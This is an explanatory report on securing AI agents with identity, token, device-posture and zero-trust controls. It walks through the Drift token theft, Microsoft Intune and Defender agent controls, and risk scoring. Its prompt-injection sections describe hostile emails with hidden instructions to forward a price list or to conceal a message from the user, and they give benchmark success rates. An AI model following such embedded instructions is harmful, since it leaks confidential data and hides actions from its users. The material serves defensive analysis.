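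Warnings reached Drift's customers slowly. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft told customers to reconnect the two products but, as Krebs on Security noted, did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens. Cloudflare learned on August 23 that the breach affected it (Cloudflare, 2025). On August 28, eight days after the tokens were revoked, Google advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the product as compromised, whichever service it gave access to.

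Okta, which sells sign-in software, also used Drift, and the attackers tried one of its tokens. The attempt failed because Okta's Salesforce accepted Drift's connections only from approved internet addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* calls this restriction the most important control in preventing a breach. It is similar to DPoP but cruder, because it ties a token to a location instead of a key. The blocked attempts are the best direct evidence of which measure worked, though Okta has products to sell. Few companies do the same, according to CyberScoop, because someone has to set up the restrictions by hand, often with help from every vendor involved.

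DPoP might also have stopped the attackers if Salesloft had kept the signing keys in separate hardware that they could not reach. If the keys had been in the same place as the tokens, the attackers would probably have taken both. Short token lifetimes seem less useful here. Three minutes was long enough to copy Cloudflare's support cases, and the attackers may have been able to renew their access tokens, since Salesloft had to revoke refresh tokens as well.

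Narrower permissions would probably have prevented much of the damage. A chatbot that creates sales leads has little obvious need to export thousands of support cases. Customers could also have lost fewer secrets by keeping long-lived keys out of support messages. NIST warns about the same habit in configuration files and logs.

The attackers did not have to deceive the chatbot, so better model behavior would not have helped. Monitoring was also difficult. Joshua Wright of the security firm Counter Hack, quoted by Krebs on Security, argues that attacks with legitimate tokens often escape notice because the attacker uses only access that the real user already had. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes how, from late October 2025, attackers again stole tokens, this time from the business application Gainsight, and used them against an undisclosed number of Salesforce customers.

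### Where NIST's agent identity project stands

NIST has finalized guidance on tokens but not on agents. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) drafted *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* that December, and NIST (2026) published the final version on September 15. It covers how federal agencies and their cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to Jadhav's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (2026). The guidance applies equally to agents' and employees' tokens, but it does not specify how much authority an agent should have.

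The agent project began in February 2026 with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. They proposed to use commercial products to build a working example in NIST's laboratory and to publish a practice guide. The first stage would cover agents that a company runs itself for office work, security analysis or software development. It would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a customer's agent that writes to the sales mailbox.

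The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The listing still describes the demonstration as planned. Two blog posts have followed the paper. The first contained the warnings about credentials, and the second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on October 27. By mid-November, NIST had also released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the status as "Soliciting Comments" and invites feedback with no closing date. The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".

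A company connecting a sales agent this winter therefore has no NIST practice guide to follow. In August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, as PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported.

### A valid credential and the wrong action

Suppose the company has done everything the finished standards allow. The northern sales agent has its own identity. Its tokens last ten minutes, and each works at only one service and only with the harness's private key. Someone pretending to be a buyer at Harlow then emails to ask for Harlow's contract history. The agent opens the record with its database token and sends the history with its mail token. Nobody has stolen either token, and the log correctly identifies the agent.

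A laptop's certificate also cannot show whether a salesperson is downloading the customer list for a meeting or for a new job with a competitor. The company relies on the salesperson to know which use is allowed, and can enforce the employment contract if they misuse the list.

OpenAI wants authority to be tied to the task, so that a credential for the running agent does not by itself permit an action. For the sales agent, that could mean issuing a new token for each email and limiting it to the record of the customer who wrote. This would have kept Harlow's price from its competitor, provided the customer was identified correctly. If the agent identifies the customer, the false buyer can mislead it and the token will open Harlow's record. If the token service relies on the sender's verified address, it will refuse the false buyer, but also a real buyer who writes from a new address.

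The difficulty grows with the variety of the agent's work. Booth and colleagues ask the public how an organization can set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict the actions it will need, and how an agent might convey what it intends to do. Sending every unclear case to a person would help until that person developed the approval fatigue that NIST describes.

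## Device health checks and the blocking of unapproved agents

A certificate shows which laptop is requesting access, but the laptop may have picked up malware or lost its disk encryption since the company issued the certificate. Companies therefore also check the laptop's condition. In November 2026, Microsoft began letting customers include AI applications in this check, so a Windows computer with a forbidden one installed can lose access to company data.

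### How a posture check reaches a verdict

Suppose the company's compliance policy requires a recent version of Windows, an encrypted disk, a working firewall and current antivirus software. The company manages its laptops with Intune, which has to check whether the salesperson's laptop meets all four.

Most health check results come from the laptop's own software. Intune queries Windows for its version number or the state of the firewall, and the laptop sends this information to Intune's servers. This method can cover almost anything Windows tracks, including installed applications, but malware with full control of Windows can falsify the results. In May 2026, Microsoft advised administrators to treat certain values that devices supply for its compliance reports as informational only.

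Hardware attestation provides stronger evidence but covers fewer things. When the laptop starts, each piece of startup software calculates a fingerprint of the next piece before running it, and records that fingerprint in the laptop's security chip. The chip combines each fingerprint with the earlier ones, and no program can reset the result without restarting the laptop. An attestation service then sends the chip a challenge like the one at sign-in, and the chip signs the challenge together with the combined result. The laptop also sends a log of what it loaded, which the service checks against the signed result.

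Attestation can show that the laptop started with unmodified system software, or that disk encryption was on at the time, but it describes only the startup. The signed result stays the same if the salesperson later downloads an infostealer or installs an AI agent, so a check for agents has to rely on the weaker kind of evidence.

Intune compares the values it has collected with the policy and normally marks the laptop noncompliant if it fails any requirement. According to Prelude Security's *Understanding the Default Device Compliance Policy in Intune*, it also checks that every enrolled device has at least one policy assigned, that the device has reported recently, and that its registered user still exists and holds a license.

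The company decides what happens when a laptop fails a check. It might email the salesperson instructions and allow a few days to install a missing update, but mark a laptop with an unencrypted disk noncompliant immediately. Conditional access then blocks the noncompliant laptop's requests for company data until it passes a new check.

### Old results and flawed products

The result of a device health check can be hours out of date. According to Microsoft's documentation, a Windows laptop first contacts Intune every three minutes for 15 minutes, then every 15 minutes for two hours, and after that about every eight hours. If an employee turns off the firewall just after a 9 a.m. check, the company may not find out until 5 p.m.

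The delay also hurts employees who have fixed a problem. Companies can write custom checks, which are scripts that test things Intune does not cover. According to Patch My PC, which sells software for updating applications, these scripts run every eight hours, and Intune cannot trigger one early with a push notification. A repaired laptop may therefore stay locked out for most of a working day unless its user starts a check by hand.

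A laptop that stops reporting can remain marked as compliant for much longer. By default, Intune allows 30 days without contact before the laptop fails the check for recent activity. A company can shorten this period, but a two-week limit would lock out anyone returning from a three-week vacation.

The products that carry out these checks can have flaws. *Zero Trust, Total Bust* (Cash and Warren, 2025), presented at the DEF CON security conference in August 2025, describes research by the security firm AmberWolf on zero trust network access products from Zscaler, Netskope and Check Point. Companies use such products in place of a VPN. A program on the laptop connects to the vendor's cloud service, which checks the user and the device before passing the connection on to an internal application. Cash and Warren showed that they could get past both the login and the device posture check. One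 of the posture checks they bypassed relied on a hardware identifier that they could fake.

Forrester's *Is Zero Trust Canceled?* adds that the research took seven months and also turned up a server that exposed login material and ways to impersonate users. Zscaler fixed its flaw the same day it was reported, though the flaw briefly reappeared several days later. The talk's subtitle refers to breaking into thousands of VPNs with one bug. Forrester agrees that an attack on that scale would have been possible, but points out that the researchers did not carry one out.

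Forrester's analysts argue that faulty products do not discredit zero trust, just as bad cement does not discredit the design of skyscrapers. That seems right, since the design also calls for segmentation and least privilege in case one check fails. But the analysts acknowledge that a company using these products shifts its trust from its network to the checker, which guards many systems at once. The problem may not be limited to three vendors. *Evaluating Zero Trust Network Access*, a paper from the SANS Technology Institute, reports gaps found in hands-on tests of five leading products.

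Because an identifier can be faked, a company is better off basing its most important checks on signatures from the laptop's security chip where possible.

### Finding the agents on a laptop

A laptop with an unapproved agent can pass all the checks described so far. The Microsoft announcement *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) explains that local agents run as ordinary processes with their user's permissions.

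Microsoft has two ways of finding these agents. One is Defender, its security software, which searches computers for agents it recognizes. The search covered more than 20 types when it launched in June. By November, administrators could find 60 types on Windows, with 65 planned, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which relays reporting by Dark Reading. Defender also records some of an agent's settings, such as whether it asks its user to approve each step.

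Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. In Microsoft's example, Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, runs in 15 project folders on one computer. Defender lists it once, although the 15 copies could have different instructions and tasks.

The other way is Intune's application inventory, a list of the programs installed on each computer. The new compliance policy uses this second list to decide which laptops to block, so a company may see an agent in Defender but be unable to name it in the policy.

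### The restricted list and the block

Microsoft (2026) announced the feature, called a software compliance policy, as a public preview on November 17. Jeroen Burgerhout, who writes about Intune, describes it in *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) as the same process companies already use to check system versions and encryption, extended to installed agents.

Suppose the company wants to bar its salespeople from using ChatGPT Desktop, OpenAI's application for personal computers. An administrator first turns on the application inventory and looks up the program's identifier, which is the installer's product code for a conventional Windows program or the full package name for a Microsoft Store program. The administrator then adds the identifier to the restricted list and assigns the policy to the sales team. A separate conditional access rule must also require a compliant device, because otherwise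 the compliance result has no effect on access.

In an example from *Software Compliance Policy In Intune Helps Detect And Block Unauthorized AI Agents* (Nair, 2026), Intune finds ChatGPT Desktop on a salesperson's laptop and marks the laptop noncompliant. The administrator can have Intune email the salesperson immediately, and the company's self-service app displays a request to uninstall the program. After removing it, the salesperson can request a new check without waiting for the next scheduled one.

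According to Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026), the block applies to the whole laptop, even when ChatGPT Desktop is not running. A salesperson who installed the program could lose access to email, files and Teams. The policy does not stop the program itself, so ChatGPT Desktop could still open a customer list already saved on the laptop.

### What the preview misses

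The policy can restrict only programs that appear in the application inventory. Microsoft's guide states that, during the preview, administrators cannot select editor extensions (add-ons that put an agent inside a program for writing code), npm packages (software that developers install from the npm service by typing a command) or standalone executables (program files that run without an installer). Many coding agents come in one of these forms.

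KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents*, published on December 5, concludes that the policy suits desktop applications well but suits command-line tools, which people operate by typing instructions in a text window, poorly. The report compares this narrow coverage with Microsoft's December security roundup, which describes the policy as acting on "specific unapproved agents". In practice, the policy acts on applications, so an agent that can run inside several may need an entry for each.

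The policy also misses some computers. The inventory is off until an administrator assigns a configuration profile to collect it, and the identifier needed for the restricted list is an optional field in that profile. The inventory covers only Windows 10 and 11 computers that are enrolled in Intune and joined to the company's Entra directory. KBY Technologies warns that computers employees have registered with Entra but not joined to it, as is common with personal ones, may never appear.

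An update could also stop a company's entry from matching, because the full name of a Store package includes its version number. The company should test the entry after the application updates itself.

The software policy leaves a larger gap than any of these because it lists only what a laptop must not have, so a new agent passes until somebody adds it. An encryption rule avoids this problem because a laptop fails unless it can show that encryption is on. In the software policy, "unapproved" covers only agents that the company already knows about and has decided to forbid. Defender's discovery list can help the company notice new agents, but only if Microsoft recognizes them.

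The Microsoft 365 admin center, where administrators manage a company's subscriptions, offers a separate way to block local agents. *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre* (Nair, 2026) lists 23 agents that administrators could detect there in late November. They could block only seven, including six editor extensions. The admin center and the software policy partly complement each other, since the software policy cannot restrict extensions. But Claude Code's command-line version was among the 16 agents that administrators could detect but not block in the admin center, and it may also be missing from the application inventory.

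### The OpenClaw baseline

Microsoft had earlier tried to stop one agent, OpenClaw, from running at all. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people install on their own computers and can connect to their email and files. In its May preview, Microsoft let administrators block OpenClaw on Windows computers enrolled in Intune, though the block took between 15 minutes and eight hours to take effect.

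Microsoft's *Local AI Agent Baseline*, a related template of settings, shows how difficult this is. OpenClaw needs Node.js, a common program that runs JavaScript. The baseline therefore adds two firewall rules that block Node.js from making outgoing connections, one for each of two standard installation folders. OpenClaw might remain on the computer, but it could not reach its model or send an email through a copy of Node.js in either folder.

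Microsoft warns that the settings might not block every way of running an agent and might block other software. Both problems arise because the rules target Node.js in particular folders. Many harmless programs use Node.js, so an internal sales tool could stop working when the rules take effect. The rules also do not cover copies of Node.js in other folders.

Microsoft's documentation for the template says that the baseline restricts Windows Subsystem for Linux, a feature for running Linux programs on a Windows computer, but it lists the two settings that allow this feature as enabled by default. An administrator should therefore test what the template does before relying on it.

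The software compliance policy identifies software more precisely than the baseline, so it won't disable an unrelated program by accident, but it cuts off the whole laptop because of one application. The baseline doesn't affect the rest of the salesperson's work if nothing else on the laptop needs Node.js.

### Defender's check on what an agent reads

Defender can also intervene while a local agent is working. It relies mainly on hooks, points where an agent's harness lets another program inspect what is happening. According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender examines the user's prompt, each tool call before the agent makes it, and each tool's response.

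Suppose the northern region's manager uses Claude Desktop, which the company has approved, with a tool that reads the sales mailbox. An email that looks like a request for a quote contains hidden text instructing the agent to forward the price list to an outside address. When the tool returns the email, the harness passes the email's text to Defender for scanning. If Defender detects the prompt injection, it can stop the agent before the price list leaves the laptop.

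Defender's response depends on its mode. In block mode, it stops the action, notifies the manager and alerts the security team. In audit mode, it lets the action continue and records the detection. In October, Nair (2026) noted in *Securing AI Agents With Runtime Protection Using Microsoft Defender And Intune* that the protection was off by default, so a company with Defender on every laptop may still not have this check.

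In June, the protection covered only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, an independent analyst's report, called the range "narrow but important" (Miller, 2026). According to Burgerhout, Microsoft had declared the Windows version ready for general use by mid-November and extended it to more agents. For OpenClaw and ChatGPT Desktop, it inspects network traffic instead of using hooks. Microsoft also added settings for Macs in November (Microsoft, 2026).

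The three current controls cover different kinds of agent:

| Control | Desktop applications | Command-line agents | Editor extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software compliance policy | Can restrict those in Intune's inventory | Misses npm packages and standalone files | Cannot restrict them |
| Block in the admin center, from Nair's list | Detects them but cannot block them | Can block only Gemini CLI | Can block all six listed |
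| Defender's protection while an agent runs | Covers several, including Claude Desktop and ChatGPT Desktop | Covers Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI | Covers those for Claude Code and GitHub Copilot in VS Code |

Defender is probably the most useful option for a company that wants to restrict the command-line version of Claude Code. It can stop some attacks on the agent, but it can't keep employees from using Claude Code.

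### Why companies audit before they block

Device administrators learned to try out a rule before enforcing it. A company that suddenly requires the newest version of Windows may discover that the computers in its warehouse cannot run it. Conditional access has a report-only mode for this reason. The sign-in service evaluates the new rule and logs whom it would have refused, but lets everyone in.

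KBY Technologies recommends the same order for the software compliance policy. A company would collect the inventory from a pilot group, see which AI applications people have, and test the block with a harmless program. Burgerhout also advises "Audit first, block later" and worries that a block could break developer tools that depend on whatever was blocked. The Node.js rules in the OpenClaw baseline could easily do this.

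A trial works well here because the rule only has to detect whether the application is installed. If it correctly detects ChatGPT Desktop on 50 laptops in the sales department, it will probably do so on 500 similar laptops elsewhere. If the trial also shows that 30 of the 50 salespeople have installed the program, a ban would interrupt most of the department's work, and the company might do better to approve a version it can manage.

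Defender's checks are harder to try out. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode on a few computers where people actively use agents, reviewing the alerts for one to two weeks and reporting false alarms before turning on blocking. Two weeks may be enough to reveal common false alarms, such as one triggered by a customer's email that says "ignore my previous message", but not how many attacks Defender misses, because a missed attack produces no alert. The company would have to send its own test messages to find that out.

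Audit mode also lets a real attack succeed. An agent in Defender's audit mode is no worse off than before, like an unencrypted laptop during the trial of a new encryption rule, but Microsoft suggests running the trial where agents are busiest, which is also where a hidden instruction is most likely to turn up. A company could reduce the risk by choosing computers whose users have little access to customer data. It should also read the alerts daily, because Defender gives detections in audit mode its lowest severity, "informational", even if the agent has sent out a price list.

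### An installed agent and what it does

The compliance policy checks only whether a program is installed. If a salesperson installs ChatGPT Desktop and never opens it, the laptop loses access to company data. Another salesperson's laptop remains compliant even if that person uses an approved agent that quotes Harlow's price to Harlow's competitor.

Lists of forbidden programs work better against malware than against AI agents. An infostealer has no legitimate use in a sales department, so a company that finds one knows nearly everything it needs to know about what the program will do. An agent application can sort an inbox or reveal a confidential price, depending on its instructions, its tools and the emails it reads, so banning it prevents the useful work as well as the leak.

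Defender comes closer to checking an agent's conduct because it inspects individual actions. But it looks for prompt injection, and the sales agent can make many mistakes without being attacked. If a customer asks for 20% off and the agent agrees, the customer's email contains no hidden instruction for Defender to find.

The laptop policy also cannot control personal cloud agents such as Dots, or the company's own sales agents if their harnesses run in a data center. The northern region's sales agent could give customers last year's prices even if every laptop in the region were compliant.

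## Whether an agent can pass a health check of its own

The signals a company uses to check employees, such as a second proof of identity, a managed device or a familiar location, are of little use for checking the northern sales agent itself. Microsoft points out that agents usually present none of these when they obtain access tokens, so the company first has to decide what to measure instead.

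### What an agent's posture consists of

The closest equivalent to device posture is everything that shapes the agent's behavior before an email arrives. That includes its model, harness, instructions and tools, the other software it depends on, and the machine it runs on. OpenAI recommends treating an agent's identity as a combination of such facts, starting with an agent bill of materials. This lists the software behind the agent, with evidence of where each component came from and whether anyone has altered it.

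For the sales agent, the list might include the harness, the connector to the customer database and a small library that opens email attachments. If researchers find a flaw in that library, the company can search its lists to see which of the five regional agents use it. The company also needs evidence that each running agent matches its list, and that evidence is stronger for some parts than others.

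| Part of the agent | How the company could check it | A change that should trigger a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Read the model name in the provider's reply | The provider replaces or retires the version |
| Harness | Compare a fingerprint of the program with the approved one | A new release, or a setting that removes an approval step |
| Instructions | Compare a fingerprint of the text with the approved one | An edit to what the agent may offer or disclose |
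| Connected tools | Compare each tool's actions with a saved list | A tool gains a new action or destination |
| Other software | Compare the installed packages with a signed bill of materials | Someone adds or replaces a component |
| Machine | Use hardware attestation, as for a laptop | The agent moves to a different environment |

A fingerprint shows that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. It stops matching whether someone corrects a comma in the sales agent's instructions or raises the maximum discount from 5% to 50%, so a person or another program has to read the new text.

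The model is the hardest part to verify because the company usually cannot inspect it and has to rely on the name the provider returns. The model that answers may also differ from the one the company selected. Anthropic explains in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a safety report published with the model) that some requests set off a filter for hacking or biology and go to an older model, such as Claude Opus 4.8. In one set of security tests, this happened in 23% of runs. It was most common in coding and affected fewer than 10% of runs in which the agent worked through tools, as the sales agent does. The company would still need to record both the main model and the fallback.

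If an outside provider operates the harness, the company may be unable to make several of these checks itself. OpenAI advises security teams to find out what evidence the provider can supply.

### When to review an agent again

OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new place to run, if the change could affect what the agent can do. Some of these changes come from outside the organization. For example, a vendor's update might let a connector edit customer records that it could previously only read. OpenAI advises keeping the new action unavailable until the connector's owner has reviewed it.

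The reviewer also has to consider the tools together, because a tool for reading prices and a tool for sending email can each be harmless alone but leak information when used together.

Any notes the agent keeps between conversations are harder to review. They may change with every customer, so the company has no approved copy to compare them with. OpenAI lists memory poisoning among the failures to test for, because a harmful instruction stored during one task can influence later ones. The company could avoid the problem by giving the sales agent no memory beyond the customer database, but the agent would then have to ask some customers the same questions again.

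### The email as part of the configuration

A laptop's condition changes when someone installs a program or turns off a protection, which happens rarely enough that an eight-hour-old check result is usually still correct. The sales agent's model, harness and instructions may change even less often. But the model chooses each action based on a single body of text that contains both the company's instructions and the latest email. While the agent works on a stranger's email, that email is in effect part of its configuration, and nobody at the company has approved it.

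An infected email attachment can harm a laptop, but it usually leaves behind a malicious file or a changed setting that a later check might find. If the sales agent sends out the price list because of a hostile email, it may then move on to the next customer with the same model, harness and instructions, so all of its fingerprints would match those from before the leak.

An agent that passes a posture check may still handle the next email unsafely. How much this matters depends on how often hostile text succeeds in manipulating the agent.

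### Measurements of prompt injection

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition held by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models in 41 scenarios by hiding instructions in material such as emails, code files and web pages. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant for urgent messages, and a fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

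In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a stranger writing to a sales mailbox would have to guess. But the sales agent may be easier to attack in two ways. A false buyer can exchange several emails with it, which the competition did not allow, and has less need to hide anything in the agent's final reply, because no employee is waiting to read it at 2 a.m.

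Gray Swan also turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. According to Anthropic, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant of the other companies' models tested, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. The Claude models ran without safeguards made specifically for prompt injection. In scenarios where the agent worked through tools, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts.

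That last result is the closest to the sales agent's work, and it is encouraging. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and a real attacker can invent new ones. Anthropic warns that such sets can give "a false sense of security", so it also reports tests with other kinds of attack. For the coding and computer-use tests, Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its attempts. For the browser test, Anthropic used attacks it had developed against an older Claude model.

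| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts without injection safeguards | Successful attempts with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 coding scenarios, earlier Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| 40 coding scenarios, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| 14 scenarios using a computer's screen and mouse | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 110 browser scenarios | 10 | 2.64% | 0% |

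The safeguards in the first three tests were probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test added a filter that can block dangerous actions. Anthropic regards the stronger coding attacker as a stress test rather than a forecast, because Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios it later attacked. Even with the probes, that attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

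The stronger attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 only when the older fallback model answered, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A posture record that listed only Fable 5.1 would have left out the model that the attacks worked on. The fallback made no such difference on the fixed benchmark, so its effect seems to depend on the attack.

These figures may not apply to the next model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, summarizes the model's results as similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. Other developers have published less. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that OpenAI gave one score for known attacks on GPT-5.5's connectors, while Google gave no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*,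 a benchmark built around office tasks, reports successful attacks even on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has an interest in showing that the danger remains.

The tests also give a reason to check posture, since the choice of model and whether the safeguards are on can change the attacks' success rate many times over. A company could require a tested model and active injection safeguards for any agent that reads outside mail, much as it requires disk encryption on laptops. An agent that met the requirement would be harder to misdirect, though an attacker could still succeed by trying often enough.

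### The chance that one of 100 messages succeeds

Suppose each hostile email has a probability p of misdirecting the sales agent. The probability that it fails is then 1 - p. If the emails are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for the others, the probability that all n of them fail is (1 - p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 - (1 - p)^n

If each email has a 1% chance of succeeding and the attacker sends 100, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If a better model lowers the success rate per email to 0.1%, the attacker's chance falls to about 10%, but sending 1,000 emails, which costs very little, raises it back to about 63%.

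Only hostile emails count toward n, so a mailbox that receives 100 ordinary messages a day does not face these odds daily. The published success rates are also a poor guide to p for the sales agent, because they come from attackers with unusual knowledge of their targets.

The emails may not be independent either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two rates would have been about 38% and 99%. VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from a test where it operated a computer through its screen, are also lower than independent attempts would produce. Attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, or 57.1% with safeguards. With independent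 attempts, the rate after 200 would have been almost 100% without safeguards.

The likely reason is that an average hides differences between attacks and tasks. Suppose a hidden instruction always works in one scenario out of 100 and never in the others. Its average success rate is 1%, but repeating it 100 times in any of the other 99 scenarios still fails. In general, when p varies between scenarios, using its average in the formula gives a result that is too high.

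In an extreme case, an attacker sends the same email to 100 agents that run the same model with the same instructions, and each agent has a 1% chance of falling for it. If the results are independent, at least one agent is likely to fall for it. If the agents all react alike, the chance of any success may stay at 1%, but a success would affect all 100. On average, one agent falls for the email in either case. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends one email to a thousand inboxes without having to tailor it to any particular user. The company's five regional sales agents share a blueprint and probably a model, so they are more exposed to a shared failure than five salespeople would be.

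An attacker who learns from failures can improve their odds, since the hundredth email may be much better than the first. In the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so later attempts were on average about as effective as earlier ones. But that result combines many people, models and scenarios, so it does not show how one determined attacker would improve. Repeated attempts on a real mailbox also give the company more chances to notice the attacker and block the sender.

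The same problem affects the tests. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates from their data, so two attacks that differed by a single character would both have stayed in. A company testing its own agent would learn more from 20 different tricks than from 1,000 rewordings of one.

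### Scoring what an agent does

An organization can also judge an agent by its behavior over time. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, which looks for signs that an attacker has taken over an account, establishes a baseline of normal activity for each agent with an Entra identity and flags departures from it.

The service can flag an agent that opens resources it does not usually use, signs in far more often than usual or tries to access something without permission. It also checks whether the agent acted for a user whose own account appears compromised, and whether its activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft. After investigating, an administrator can mark the agent as compromised, which sets its risk level to high. The company can then use the risk level in an access rule. Microsoft warns that without such a rule, the service may record an agent as high risk while the agent continues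 to receive tokens.

Suppose a hidden instruction tells the northern sales agent to search the finance team's folders. The agent has never opened them, so the attempt could raise its score whether or not it has permission. If the instruction instead tells the agent to send Harlow's prices to a competitor, the agent opens a customer record and sends an email, as it does all day, so probably none of the automatic signals would flag it.

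A baseline can also cause false alarms. If a trade fair triples the number of inquiries, the northern agent may sign in far more often than usual. A new agent has little history for comparison, and a helper that exists for a minute may never build one. Microsoft lets administrators mark an agent as safe after a false alarm, or dismiss a risk that turned out to be real but harmless.

There is little public evidence of how accurate the scores are. Microsoft's deployment guidance describes the user impact of blocking high-risk agents as low because "legitimate agents are unaffected". This assurance is not a measured error rate, and the trade fair example shows how a legitimate agent could look abnormal. A useful test would run known injection attacks against agents doing ordinary work, then count how many attacks raised the score before any damage and how many harmless agents the service flagged.

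Microsoft's Insider Risk Management, which companies also use to look for employees who mishandle data, produces a separate score. In an online question session in May, a Microsoft (2026) employee explained that it compares an agent's responses, data access and sharing with the company's policies and with past behavior. The tool might therefore detect the email to Harlow's competitor, which the sign-in signals would miss. A customer then asked whether any documentation explained the scoring and what the policy indicators were. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Microsoft's New Security Tools Can Restrict AI Agents That Go Off Track* that Microsoft announced further controls in October for monitoring risky agents and restricting their access.

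### When the score arrives too late

Microsoft's documentation from the spring classes all of the Entra signals for agents as "offline", meaning that they come from analysis after a sign-in and can affect only later requests. If the northern agent opens the finance folders at 2 a.m. and emails their contents a few seconds later, a high risk score at 2:30 may stop further theft but cannot recall the email.

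Device risk levels have the same delay. Security software such as Defender gives a laptop a risk level based on the threats it has detected, and a compliance policy can set a maximum. The company can block the laptop only after malware does something suspicious and the software detects it and raises the level.

The delay often matters less for a laptop. An attacker who has infected one may still need time to find passwords and reach other machines before starting a ransomware attack, so a warning an hour later can prevent most of the damage. The laptop also stays infected and may set off more alerts. The sales agent, however, can leak data in one reply and then return to normal work, so there is little evidence on which to base a score.

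A score that rises only after an attack is more useful when the attacker has further targets. If the northern agent's score rises after one hostile email, the security team can look for the same message in the other four regional mailboxes and suspend those agents before they read it. This fails if the attacker sent all five copies at once.

A check on each action, such as Defender's inspection of tool calls or the filter in Anthropic's browser test, can prevent a leak. But it has to evaluate the action immediately, and it may not be able to distinguish Harlow's real buyer from an impostor.

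## Deciding each access request

When a salesperson opens a customer's record, software uses the laptop's registry entry, certificate and health check to decide whether to allow access, usually within a second. It makes the same decision about the sales agent's requests, but with much less evidence.

### The policy engine and the trust score

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, by Rose and colleagues, divides the handling of each access request among three components. A policy engine decides whether to grant the request. A policy administrator carries out the decision, for example by issuing or canceling a session token. A policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource, and passes or blocks traffic as the administrator directs. One product may do all three jobs, but a company can also put an enforcement point in front of each of its systems and run them from a single engine.

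The engine starts with the request, including which resource it is for and what software sent it. It then looks up the person's account and roles, the device's inventory entry and latest condition, and the resource's requirements. It may also use outside reports of current attacks.

Rose and colleagues describe two ways of combining the evidence. With fixed criteria, the request has to meet every condition on a list. With a weighted score, the engine gives each piece of evidence a value, multiplies it by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A request that falls short may still receive limited access, such as permission to read a file but not to change it.

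Suppose the company awards up to 100 points and requires 80, and a salesperson's laptop has its disk encryption turned off.

| Evidence | Maximum points | Laptop in the office | Same laptop in a hotel abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Device condition | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Location | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Past behavior | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 75 |

With scoring, the laptop gets access in the office but not in the hotel, while a fixed rule requiring encryption would block it in both places. Letting good evidence make up for bad is sensible when the laptop is missing a minor patch. It is harder to defend when the disk is unencrypted, since a thief can steal a laptop from an office too. The weights are also guesses, which makes it hard to explain a score of 75 to the salesperson who receives it.

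The engine can evaluate each request alone or take recent history into account. Rose and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who normally opens 20 or 30 personnel records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. Each request is valid, so an engine that evaluates each one alone grants them all.

### One request from a laptop

Microsoft's version of the policy engine is Conditional Access, part of Entra. Its rules are if-then statements, so it mainly applies fixed criteria, although a criterion can use a risk level that Microsoft has calculated as a score.

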